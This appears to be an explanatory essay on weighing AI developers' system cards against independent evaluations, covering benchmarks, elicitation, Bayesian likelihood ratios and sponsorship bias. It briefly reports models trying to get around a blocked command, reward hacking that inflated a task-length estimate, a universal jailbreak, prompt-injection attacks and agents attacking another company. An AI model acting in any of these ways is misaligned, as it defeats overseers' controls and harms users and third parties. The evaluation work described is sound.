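# Developers' own results and independent evaluations of AI models: how to weigh claims about safeguards and cyber capabilities

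## What developers publish about a model, and who else tests it

When a company releases a large AI model, it usually publishes a report on it, called a system card or sometimes a model card. In it, the developer describes what the model can do, how staff tested it for danger and which safeguards are in place. The developer writes the card and chooses and runs most of the tests. A smaller number of outside groups, such as government institutes, security companies and research non-profits, test some of the same models. Their results appear partly in their own reports and partly in the developer's card.

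*Independent Evaluations* (2024), a chapter by NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, gives the usual reasons for wanting both developers' own tests and independent ones. Developers have access to material that outsiders don't, and in 2024 in-house testing was further along than outside testing. But developers may judge their own work leniently, and auditing in other fields relies on independent assessors.

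### Inside a system card

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a useful example of what developers publish, partly because it is so long. It now has twelve chapters, 36 tables and 99 figures. It opens with seven headline claims about safety. Later chapters cover the model's handling of harmful requests, resistance to manipulation, health advice, factual errors and conduct as an agent (when it acts through tools over many steps instead of just answering), as well as whether a monitor can catch it misbehaving. Chapter ten covers the most dangerous capabilities and the protections against them.

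Many of these chapters contain benchmark tables. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, and the table shows the new model's score beside those of older models. Many choices go into each score. For example, HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's test of how well a model assists clinicians, awards points for each thing a good answer should include, so long answers tend to score higher. OpenAI therefore deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond the first 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters and earned 68.2 points out of 100 before the deduction, which lowered the headline score by about 3.5 points to 64.7. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, scores 60.5 under the same rule. The adjustment seems sensible, and OpenAI documents it, but the adjusted scores aren't comparable with another company's unadjusted score.

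OpenAI reports tests of safeguards in two chapters. In chapter five, it tries jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse. It runs these tests without the filters that surround the model in the product, so the refusal rates in that chapter don't measure what a ChatGPT user could extract. Chapter ten covers the full set of safeguards: trained refusals, classifiers that scan conversations and block some answers, reviews of suspicious accounts, and access programmes that keep the riskiest abilities for vetted users.

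The card also changes after publication. A log at the top lists six changes on three dates in September 2026. On 9 September OpenAI reworked the chapter on alignment (roughly, whether the model keeps to what its users and developers intend) and added a warning that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings. The headline claim that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor now ends with a pointer to those limitations. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a separate page that carries the launch date and the same seven claims, has no such pointer. On 22 September OpenAI replaced Astra's HealthBench scores because it had misconfigured the original runs. The card shows only the new values, so scores copied from it in the first nineteen days may no longer match.

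OpenAI also updated several of its alignment tests and put the new results in an appendix, leaving the old ones in the main text. One of these tests starts just after a second model has blocked a command, and counts how often the tested model tries to get around the block. The main text reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5% of runs, while the appendix reports 7.3%. The two figures come from different versions of the test that share a name, so a citation without a date and a chapter could refer to either.

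### What the claims are claims about

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), a set of recommendations for outside evaluators, distinguishes three kinds of claim. A capability claim is that the model can do something, such as find a flaw in a browser or troubleshoot a virology experiment. A safeguard claim is that the protections stop something, and a comparison claim is that one model does better than another under the same conditions. Each kind needs a different set-up, so a single experiment will seldom support all three. To test a capability claim, the evaluator should give the model every reasonable advantage. To test a safeguard claim, the evaluator should give the attacker every reasonable advantage. A comparison requires holding the conditions fixed, even if they disadvantage one of the models.

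Five of the seven headline claims about Astra compare it with GPT-5.6 Sol. Four of these comparisons favour Astra, and the fifth is that its written reasoning is harder to monitor. Comparisons are informative, but they don't show how well Astra performs in absolute terms. Gray Swan, a company that builds automated attack tools, tried 1,810 attacks that place malicious instructions in material the model reads while working. OpenAI reports that, with 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate fell from 27.0% against Sol to 8.5% against Astra. That is a large improvement, but the attacker still succeeds in roughly one scenario in twelve.

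OpenAI warns that its scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched. It also says readers should generally not compare figures across system cards, because graders, datasets and policies change between them.

### How a test is run

A handful of technical terms recur in every report of this kind.

The *harness* is the software around the model during a test: its prompts, tools, memory and rules for retrying. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5, with no change to the model itself, did better on long simulated attacks when the harness condensed the earlier part of the session to keep the relevant facts available to the model.

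*Elicitation* is an evaluator's effort to draw out a model's strongest possible performance. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on catastrophic biological risks, ran its capability tests on Astra with the production classifiers switched off, because a blocked answer doesn't show what the model knows.

The *token budget* limits how many tokens (words or fragments of words) the model may read and write in one attempt. When the UK AI Security Institute raised the budget on one of its tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving at 100 million. OpenAI rightly concludes from this that such a score measures performance at that budget, not the most the model can achieve.

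In a *capture-the-flag task*, the evaluator hides a secret string, the flag, behind a security weakness. Whoever exploits the weakness can read the string, so scoring is nearly automatic. OpenAI's internal Sandbox Bench has 22 such tasks. OpenAI reports that Astra recovered the flag in 10 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol in one.

A *cyber range* is a simulated network in which an attacker has to chain many steps together. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes one called Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The model starts on a separate machine without login credentials and has to recover an administrator's password hash. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later OpenAI model, needed 73.1 million tokens in its median run, at a cost of $168.

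### The outside testers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the British government. In a December 2025 press release from the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the AI minister says the institute tests leading systems with their developers, and finds and fixes weaknesses before the systems are widely used. A government institute can also get help from other government bodies. For example, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design of Zero Energy. AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce.

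Irregular and Gray Swan are companies that test models for developers as part of their business. Irregular specialises in offensive security, and Gray Swan specialises in attacks on the models themselves. The research groups have narrower interests. METR estimates the length of tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a person. Apollo Research looks for deception and sabotage. Epoch AI and ARC Prize maintain benchmarks and publish scores for models from many developers. Epoch AI's best-known benchmarks test mathematics, and ARC Prize's use abstract puzzles.

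The Astra card contains findings from some of these bodies and none from CAISI, METR, Epoch AI or ARC Prize. The conditions differed a good deal from tester to tester:

| Tester | What it examined | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Conduct in simulated security tests and safety research; control over written reasoning | Simulations with no real network; limited time for the tests of reasoning |
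| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | Near-final version; three days, two of them with high-volume access and visible reasoning |
| SecureBio | Biological knowledge, refusals | Pre-release versions; safeguards off for capability, on for refusals |
| Irregular | Finding and exploiting security flaws | Isolated environments without public internet |
| Gray Swan | Malicious instructions in third-party material | Version with safeguards on |
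| Four firms that OpenAI does not name | Jailbreaks | Testing interface that showed which layer blocked an attempt |

All of this is called independent evaluation, but the arrangements differ in timing and funding. A test before release can still lead the developer to change the product, but the tester has little time and may see a different version from the one customers get. AISI, by contrast, published its Zero Energy results for GPT-6 Astra in December 2026, about three months after the release. Only some testers work under paid contracts with the developer.

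The most important thing for a reader to know is probably whether the safeguards were on. Help Net Security notes that AISI disabled them for Zero Energy, so its result shows what the model can do, not what an ordinary customer could get it to do. A test with the safeguards on shows what a customer could get the model to do, but a low score may only mean that the filters worked.

OpenAI sends outside evaluators guidance on how to get the most out of its models, and asks those who test capability to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent. This is good technical advice, since an evaluator who uses a model poorly will underrate it, but it also gives OpenAI some influence over how its models are tested. A developer also controls how results are presented in its system card, though the Astra card does contain material unwelcome to OpenAI. In it, OpenAI includes Apollo's view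 that the low rates of misbehaviour in Apollo's short test are not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

### Thresholds, and what follows from crossing one

Several large developers have written safety frameworks that name dangerous levels of capability in advance and commit them to stronger protections if a model reaches those levels. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two levels. High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability could open unprecedented new ones. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, so a test result can delay a release. A Critical model needs such safeguards while it is still in development, whether or not anyone plans to release it.

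Deciding whether a model has reached a capability level takes judgment. For biology, OpenAI treats a model as High if it could meaningfully help novices create known threats. OpenAI can't test that directly, so it uses four question sets about laboratory work, each with an indicative bar based on the performance of human experts. On 322 virology questions, the bar is 31%, about the level of an expert at the 80th percentile. Astra scored 55.78%, or 63.11% if its refusals count as successes. SecureBio used what appears to be the same question set, excluded refusals, and got 57.8%. All three scores clear the bar. On a second set, about tacit laboratory knowledge, the result depends on how refusals are counted. Astra scored 63.33% against a bar of 80%, but 90% with refusals counted as successes. It passed the third set and missed the fourth. OpenAI concluded that it should treat the model as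 High as a precaution.

In OpenAI's four other tests for the Critical level in biology, the model predicts the results of mostly unpublished experiments. Astra missed all four thresholds, coming closest on a test about viral shells, where it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI set three of the thresholds after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and describes them as preliminary. The company thus chooses the tests and sets the thresholds, and its leadership decides whether the safeguards suffice for a launch after a recommendation from its Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel.

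On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests, it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical level in its Preparedness Framework. Developers have an obvious incentive to place their own models just below a risk threshold, but OpenAI did not do so in this cybersecurity case. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary on the April 2025 version, had already noted that the framework did not specify responses to Critical thresholds.

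According to the card, OpenAI then encrypted the saved copies of the model and required it to pass alignment tests before employees could use it. The company also extended monitoring to all tool-using work with Astra-class models, with alerts to staff who can stop a run. Work that did not meet the new rules stopped until it complied. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) cites as reasons for these changes both the finding about Astra and an incident that summer in which OpenAI's own agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

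By the September release, OpenAI had settled on a Critical cybersecurity rating for Astra. Later that month it released two smaller models of the same generation, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which it rated High. Both used the safeguards that OpenAI had built for GPT-5.6.

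## What a test result is evidence for

In every system card, the developer asks readers to draw conclusions about the model from test scores. A safeguard may pass a test because it is good, or because nearly any safeguard would have passed. A result supports a claim to the extent that it would have come out differently if the claim were false.

### The likelihood ratio

Probability theory makes this exact. Call the claim H and the result E. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of getting the result if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false:

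LR = P(E if H is true) / P(E if H is false)

A likelihood ratio above 1 supports the claim, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. If the ratio is 1, the result is not evidence either way, even if the test looks impressive.

Bayes' rule then gives the size of the change in belief. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 50% is odds of 1, and 75% is odds of 3.

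odds after the result = odds before the result × LR

To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by themselves plus one.

Medicine routinely uses likelihood ratios. The likelihood ratio of a positive diagnosis is the test's true positive rate divided by its false positive rate, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) explains. Doctors can often look up both rates, because researchers have tried the test on people whose condition they already knew. The equivalent for an AI safeguard would be to run the test on safeguards that experts have already broken and count how many pass. System cards don't usually include this figure, so readers have to estimate it. Even a rough estimate is useful, because it helps people who disagree about a result find out which number they disagree about.

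### A worked example

In this example, a reader initially thinks the claim "the safeguard withstands expert attackers" is 50% likely to be true. The numbers below are illustrative and don't come from a real test. Each row is a separate case that starts from 50%.

| Result | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
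| The safeguard passes the developer's fixed test | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.36 | 58% |
| An expert red team finds no break | 0.98 | 0.20 | 4.9 | 83% |
| An expert red team finds a break | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.025 | about 2% |

The fixed test is a list of known attack prompts. A strong safeguard nearly always passes it, but a weak one also passes 70% of the time, perhaps because the developer trained the model on similar prompts. A pass therefore raises the probability that the safeguard is strong only from 50% to 58%.

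The red team is a group of specialists who invent new attacks. If the safeguard has a hole, they find it four times out of five, so their failure to find one is much stronger evidence that the safeguard works. When they report a break, the reader's belief that the safeguard works drops to about 2%. It stays above zero because graders sometimes count a harmless answer as a break.

A strong safeguard passes both tests at almost the same rate (95% and 98%), so nearly all of the difference in their value as evidence comes from how often a weak safeguard would pass. That rate is also the number a reader is least likely to find in a report, so indirect evidence about it is valuable: who the attackers were, how long they had, and whether they had broken similar systems before.

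Bayes' rule allows a reader to multiply together the ratios from many weak results only if a weak safeguard's chance of passing each test doesn't depend on whether it passed the others. If that were true, ten passes on fixed tests would take the reader from 50% to above 95%. But ten prompt lists from the same team probably share the same blind spots, so a weak safeguard that passes the first by luck will tend to pass the rest, and the ten passes together may be little more evidence than one.

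A reader's confidence after the test also depends on their confidence before it. If the red team finds nothing, a sceptic who starts at 20% reaches only 55%, while an optimist who starts at 80% reaches 95%. If the red team finds a break, they fall to roughly 1% and 9%, so both think the claim is probably false.

### Why successes and failures weigh differently

One example is enough to prove that a model can do something, because the claim is only that there is at least one way to get the model to do it. To say that a safeguard holds is to claim that attackers, or at least some class of them, have no way through it, and one successful attack by any of them disproves that.

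One success proves that a model has a capability, but only under the conditions of the test, which may be far from ordinary use. In the cyber-range tests that OpenAI describes, AISI turned off the cyber classifiers and gave the agents internet access so that they could find their own tools. A single success is also weak evidence of how reliably the model succeeds, and even a handful of attempts leaves the success rate very uncertain.

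A success also has to be legitimate to count as evidence of capability. METR first estimated a task length of roughly 13 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. According to OpenAI, human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, where a model gets credit through an unintended shortcut. Counting only the legitimate successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

Failures are harder to interpret. A failed attempt to get a model to carry out an attack is evidence that it can't, so the saying that absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence is too simple. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the attempt was to succeed if the model had the ability. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a reader thinks it 50% likely that the model can't carry out the attack. If the evaluator's method would bring out an existing ability only 30% of the time, a failure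 raises that belief to 59%. If it would do so 90% of the time, a failure raises it to 91%.

A search before release is usually weaker than one would like, because a few evaluators have a few weeks, while the public will go on trying prompts and tools for months. Evaluators can make up for some of this by using advantages the public won't have, such as a version of the model without refusal training or one given extra training on the task. OpenAI calls avoidable under-elicitation a measurement failure, and wants a score that is still rising to be reported as a lower bound.

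A low success rate can also matter more than it seems. If a run costs $200 and works one time in twenty, an attacker who can recognise success pays about $4,000 on average for a working attack, which is cheap for some attackers. When evaluators can measure success over repeated attempts, OpenAI recommends that they consider the expected cost of a success as well as the success rate.

For safeguards, by contrast, failing a test is stronger evidence than passing one. One confirmed break refutes the claim that the safeguard withstands attackers of that kind with that much time and money, though a safeguard that took specialists two weeks to break might still stop casual users. If the developer fixes the flaw, the break counts only against the old version, and the new version needs its own test. Passing a test supports the claim but doesn't prove it, and the strength of that support depends on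 the effort behind the attack. A low success rate on a single attempt is weak support because real attackers can try again.

A refusal counts as a success in a safeguard test, but in a capability test it makes it harder to measure what the model can do, as with Astra's score on tacit laboratory knowledge.

### Fitting the test to the claim

OpenAI's three kinds of claim (capability, comparison and safeguard robustness) call for different tests because each can be false in a different way.

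A capability estimate will be too low if the evaluator doesn't draw out the model's full ability. OpenAI asks evaluators to use the best harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably have. It also asks them to report the cost and time of the runs and explain why the set-up is a fair test of the ability. Otherwise readers can't tell whether a failure came from the model or from the software around it.

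A comparison between models can mislead if something other than the model differs. Evaluators should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same, and use either one shared harness or a small set chosen in advance. METR follows this pattern, using the same tasks and the same few harnesses for all the models in a batch. When it enlarged the task set and moved to new testing software, it announced the change and retested models with the new set-up. A shared harness may still lack a feature that one model needs. If evaluators instead run each model in its own best harness, OpenAI wants them to label the result as a comparison of whole systems.

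Safeguard tests mislead when the attacker in the test is weaker than the attacker the claim covers. OpenAI cites AISI's test of GPT-5.5 as an example of a test with a suitably strong attacker. AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex to build a harness that inserted the pattern into the conversation and kept it there from turn to turn, even after a block. A tester who only typed in prompts by hand might have missed how serious the weakness was. OpenAI adds that a test can also make safeguards look too weak by giving the attacker a budget that no real attacker would have.

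This scheme leaves out claims about how a model tends to behave when nobody is attacking it, such as whether it will sabotage its user's work. OpenAI acknowledges the gap and says that evaluators need more research on how harnesses affect such tests. The omission is large because several headline claims about Astra are of this kind. A model that can sabotage a task may almost never do so, and a single success or failure doesn't show how often it will.

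### Why it matters who reports the number

When a developer and an outside group each report that a safeguard passed the same test with the same score, the source can still matter. The reader observed only that somebody chose to publish a pass, which can have a very different likelihood ratio from the pass itself.

To see how different, go back to the illustrative fixed test, which a weak safeguard passes 70% of the time. Suppose the developer runs three independent versions of it and publishes one pass if it gets any. A weak safeguard now produces a published pass 97% of the time, and a strong one almost always. The ratio falls to about 1.03, and the reader's belief goes from 50% to 51%. The published score is correct and almost worthless. (Reporting the best of several benchmark runs distorts scores in a similar way.)

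Developers' own results can be too favourable even when nobody deliberately hides anything. Staff choose which dangers to test for, and they may choose those they already understand and have trained the model against. They check the set-up for errors if a score looks bad, but may not if it looks good. They may also repair a safeguard and re-run the test until it passes. This is sensible engineering, but it fits the safeguard to that particular test, so the pass is weaker evidence that the safeguard will stop new attacks. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists protection against blind spots among its reasons for inviting outsiders to test its models.

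NTIA warns that pressure to publish internal evaluations may make companies examine themselves less rigorously. One software trade association told the agency that compulsory disclosure would lead to less thorough tests that find fewer problems. The association has an interest in saying so, but its argument is plausible, because a company that must publish every failure has a reason not to look for failures. NTIA does want auditors to disclose the scope and method of their audits, which would at least let readers see what went untested.

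The value of an outside assessment also depends on what it checks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes assessments that confirm a developer's own work from those that apply independent methods. A confirmatory check can catch a misconfigured run or a conclusion that the data don't support. But a weak safeguard that passes the developer's test 70% of the time will probably pass again when an outsider repeats the same test, while an independent method might expose the weakness.

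Outside evaluators also have interests in what they find. A company that sells attack testing looks good when it finds a break, and it may want the developer's next contract. The wish to look good is fairly harmless for confirmed breaks, because the developer can try the attack and see whether it works. A report that the testers found nothing is much harder to check.

### Industry-funded research in medicine

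Medical researchers have studied the effect of sponsorship for decades. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* in 2017. The review pools 75 papers that compare industry-sponsored drug and medical device studies with those that had other funding. It reports its findings as risk ratios, where 1 means no difference between the two groups.

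| Outcome | Risk ratio, sponsored against other studies (95% interval) | Cochrane's grade of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Results on efficacy favour the sponsor's product | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | Moderate |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | Low |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | Very low |

A ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 in every 100 studies with other funding favoured a product, about 64 in every 100 sponsored studies would. That bias is substantial but far too small to justify ignoring sponsored research. Cochrane also found that sponsored studies were less likely to draw conclusions that agreed with their own results (ratio 0.83, confidence interval 0.70 to 0.98).

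The usual checks on method don't explain the difference. Cochrane found that sponsored and non-sponsored studies didn't differ in how researchers assigned patients to treatments, followed them up or selected outcomes to report. Sponsored studies were better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment.

Sismondo (2021), in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, argues that the bias enters through decisions that these checks miss. Companies and their contractors design, run, analyse and write up most of the trials they pay for. They can choose a rival drug, dose, patient group or trial length that suits them. They also tend to publish the trials that went well. Sismondo takes the Cochrane figures to show that funding itself biases outcomes. I am more cautious about the size of the effect, since companies may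 also fund trials of drugs they have good reason to think will work.

Later work fits the same pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. Trials that made their full protocol available were no less likely to favour the sponsor, so openness about method doesn't seem to remove this tendency.

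Some of this applies to AI developers, who also choose what to compare their products with. Most of the headline claims about Astra compare it with OpenAI's own previous model. Developers also rely on surrogate outcomes, which stand in for the outcome that matters, and OpenAI's virology questions are an example. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* examines 192 trials that compared a statin (a cholesterol-lowering drug) with another statin or a different drug, and 189 of them reported only surrogate outcomes.

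The risk ratios themselves don't apply to AI. Researchers could calculate them because medicine has thousands of fairly uniform trials with different funders, which AI lacks. Cochrane's firmest finding is also about whether products work, while a claim that a safeguard holds is closer to a claim about harms. Cochrane had only four papers on harms, and the confidence interval is wide enough to include a large bias in either direction.

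A favourable result is also harder to define for an AI developer than for a drug company. A drug company wants its drug to work, whereas an AI developer wants its model to look capable to customers but, under its own safety framework, may also want it to fall short of a dangerous threshold. Even in medicine, industry funding doesn't always go with larger reported effects. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found larger effects in animal studies without industry money, although the sponsored studies more often drew favourable conclusions (18 of 19, compared with 21 of 28 nonindustry studies). The medical evidence is therefore a good reason to look for choices that favour the developer, but not to discount every score by a fixed amount.

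### Admissions against interest

A claim that is unflattering to the person making it should get more trust than a flattering one. American courts use a version of this rule. They normally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside court and offered to prove what it asserts. The *Federal Rules of Evidence* make an exception for some statements so contrary to the speaker's financial or legal interest that a reasonable person would have made them only if they believed them. A New Jersey Courts report on the rules of evidence gives the same rationale for that state's rule.

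A company will rarely announce a weakness in its own safeguard if there isn't one, so the announcement is strong evidence that the weakness exists. For example, OpenAI has no obvious reason to make up its statement that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. An admission can also serve as a rough lower bound. When OpenAI publishes an attack success rate of 8.5%, a determined attacker's real success rate is probably higher.

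However, the rule only gives a reason to think the company is sincere, and a sincere company can still run a bad test. It also applies only to the admission. A company might concede a small fault to make the rest of its report more believable, so the admission isn't a reason to trust the report's other claims.

The more serious problem is deciding what counts as against interest. The Third Circuit (1981), a US federal appeals court, stressed that this depends on the circumstances. It gave the example of a prisoner who confesses and implicates someone else. The confession seems to harm the prisoner, who may in fact be trying to win favour with the authorities.

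Alarming claims about capability raise the same difficulty, because a company that calls its model dangerously good at hacking is also telling customers and investors that the model is very good. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accused rival developer Anthropic of using fear to market its model Claude Mythos. Altman has an obvious interest in playing down a competitor's model, and OpenAI issued a similar warning about Astra in August 2026.

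Marcus makes the accusation from outside the industry in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*. He points out that Anthropic called Mythos too dangerous to release and held meetings in Washington, that its valuation then rose, and that two months later it released the model with guardrails. One would expect these events if the warning were marketing, but one would expect roughly the same events if it were true. A company with a dangerous model would brief officials and build guardrails before a release, and investors would pay more for the company. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, so the events are little evidence for either side.

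The two explanations are easier to tell apart when a developer gives something up. OpenAI says that it halted internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security rules. Halting work delays research, and an advertising campaign wouldn't need it, although outsiders mostly have OpenAI's word that it happened. An admission that a safeguard failed deserves extra trust because it has little advertising value. How much to trust a claim of frightening capability depends on the tests behind it.

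### What developers can do better than outsiders

Outside evidence is not always better. Developers know their models and can run them in ways that outsiders can't. An outsider who didn't know that GPT-5.5 does better with a condensed history could easily have underrated it. Developers also usually have more computing power, which matters when scores are still rising at the largest computing budget available to an outsider. Developers can read the model's reasoning and test versions that never leave the company. OpenAI has given METR and Apollo Research access to reasoning records since GPT-5. But Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, warns that outside evaluators already face significant limits on access and that tighter security will make access harder.

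These advantages matter most for claims that a model *can't* do something, because the strength of that evidence depends almost entirely on how good the search was. The evaluators in the earlier illustration failed to draw out an attack. If the one with the 30% method is an honest outsider, its report of failure raises the reader's belief that the model can't carry out the attack from 50% to 59%. If the one with the 90% method is the developer, and it falsely reports finding nothing in one out of five cases where it finds the ability, its report still raises that belief to 78%. The developer would have to hide about two-thirds of the abilities it found before its report became as weak as the outsider's.

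Those numbers depend on my assumption that the developer searches three times as effectively, and a company that would rather stay below a threshold may not search that hard. That is a reason to ask developers how they tried to elicit a dangerous ability whenever they report that a model lacks it. The developer's advantage is smaller when testing safeguards. Knowing how the filters work helps an attacker, but the people who built them may overlook a weakness because of the same assumptions that caused it, and an outside team needs only one attack that they didn't think of.

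## Benchmark scores that developers report, and what outsiders get on re-running them

Benchmark scores are the easiest part of a system card to check, because many benchmarks are public and anyone with access to the model can run them. Outsiders who use a similar set-up mostly get a similar score. When the two scores are far apart, the cause is usually a choice about how the benchmark was run or scored, which results tables seldom show.

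### Choosing the benchmarks

Developers choose which benchmarks to report, and two developers' announcements may have only a handful in common. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) counted 231 benchmarks that 11 major developers highlighted when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of these, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared for only one model. The most popular, AIME 2025, consists of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition and appeared in 46.8% of the announcements. The fifteenth most popular appeared in 16%.

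Developers also describe the same benchmark in different ways. The researchers who built LiveCodeBench call it a test of coding, but developers presented it as one in only 53.7% of the announcements that used it. In others, they listed it under reasoning or agentic work, and xAI once listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

Baack and colleagues conclude that developers use benchmarks more to tell a story about progress than to measure models in a standard way. Their counts are better evidence that developers' results are hard to compare than that developers are trying to tell a story. The dataset includes models that produce images, audio and video, which need different tests, and it leaves out system cards, which may be more uniform than announcements.

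OpenAI's announcement post, *GPT-6 Astra*, has the same problem. Its results table has 40 rows and compares six models. Only seven rows have a score for all six, and 13 have no score for any competitor's model. OpenAI labels eight of the rows as internal tests, so outsiders can't readily re-run them. But it did include tests on which a competitor's model scored higher than Astra. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written academic questions, Astra scored 57.2% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%.

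### Running the test

Two people can run different versions of a benchmark under the same name. Artificial Analysis, which runs its own tests on models from many developers, combines several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index and revises the mixture from time to time. OpenAI quotes version 4.1.1 in its launch post, where Astra scores 61.2 and Fable 5.1 scores 65.7. In version 4.3, both models score 53. Astra closed the gap largely because the index had changed. Among other changes, Artificial Analysis had added a harder test of command-line work and a test of business workflows, and Astra beats Fable 5.1 on both.

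Evaluators sometimes leave tasks out as well. Epoch AI notes in a newsletter on benchmarking that OpenAI tested its models o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, because of trouble with the computing infrastructure. A model that solved 334 of those 477 problems would score 70%, but if it failed the other 23, its score on the full set would be 66.8%.

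The harness has a larger effect than most other choices. Epoch AI found that switching harnesses on SWE-bench Verified changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. The programming interface can also matter. The developer MiniMax reports a gap of 23 percentage points between its own interface and the standard one on tau-bench, a test with a simulated user.

Even small harness choices can matter. FrontierCode tests whether a model can write changes that the maintainers of a software project would accept. When OpenAI ran Astra on it, it added an instruction to avoid unnecessary test files, reuse existing code and follow the project's conventions. OpenAI says that it uses a similar instruction in Codex and didn't optimise the wording for the test. This is a reasonable way to measure what a Codex user would get, but the footnote describing the instruction covers only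 Astra, so the Claude models in the comparison may not have had it. On the main part of the benchmark, Astra scored 53.3% and two Claude models scored 53.4% and 53.5%, gaps small enough that a helpful instruction could change the order.

A limit on how many turns a model can take can also lower its score. OpenAI built a test from 20 recent flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, and reports 39.0% for Astra and 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a footnote, it attributes Sol's low score to a 300-turn limit that customers wouldn't face. With fewer limits, Sol scored 11.5%, which makes Astra's score about 3.4 times Sol's instead of about seven times. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing this, since it makes the new model look less impressive, but the table still shows 5.5% for Sol.

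### Counting attempts

When a model tries each task several times, the evaluator can report the average success rate or count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether models can work out what a program does without its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in a single attempt and 99.2% within four. Sol solved 55.9% in a single attempt and 68.7% within four.

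If Sol had a 55.9% chance of solving each task on every attempt, it would fail a given task four times in a row about 4% of the time (0.441⁴) and would solve about 96% of tasks within four attempts. It actually solved 68.7%. Many of the remaining tasks are therefore probably beyond Sol, or nearly so, and more attempts wouldn't help much.

Reporting the best of several complete runs is harder to defend, because luck inflates the score. Suppose a developer runs the same model on the same benchmark five times with equivalent settings. The scores will vary by chance around the model's true average. Assume they follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with standard deviation *s*, the typical size of that variation.

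For the best run to fall below some point, all five runs must fall below it. If one run does so with probability *p*, all five do so with probability *p*⁵. The best run is equally likely to land above or below the point where *p*⁵ = 0.5, which gives *p* = 0.871. On a normal curve, that point is 1.13*s* above the average. The mean of the best run is slightly higher, at 1.16*s*, because an unusually lucky run pulls it up. The effect grows with the number of runs, but slowly:

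| Number of runs | Average gain from reporting the best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56*s* |
| 3 | 0.85*s* |
| 5 | 1.16*s* |
| 10 | 1.54*s* |

If the true average is 80% and *s* is 2 points, a developer who reports the best of five runs will report 82.3% on average. This matters most in close comparisons. If a competitor has an equally good model and runs the test once, each of the six runs is equally likely to be the highest. Five of them are the developer's, so it will come out ahead five times out of six.

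OpenAI notes under its launch table that each score is the maximum at any effort, the setting for how long the model reasons before answering. If more reasoning reliably helps, this amounts to choosing the strongest setting, and luck has little effect. If scores have levelled off, it is close to choosing the best of several equivalent runs. On the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, with one of the two harnesses, Astra scored 98.0%, 98.4%, 99.9%, 98.4% and 98.6% as the effort rose from low to maximum. OpenAI lists 99.9% in its table, 1.2 points above the five-run average of 98.7%. That difference is trivial here, but it would be enough to reorder the FrontierCode scores.

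### Scoring and comparing

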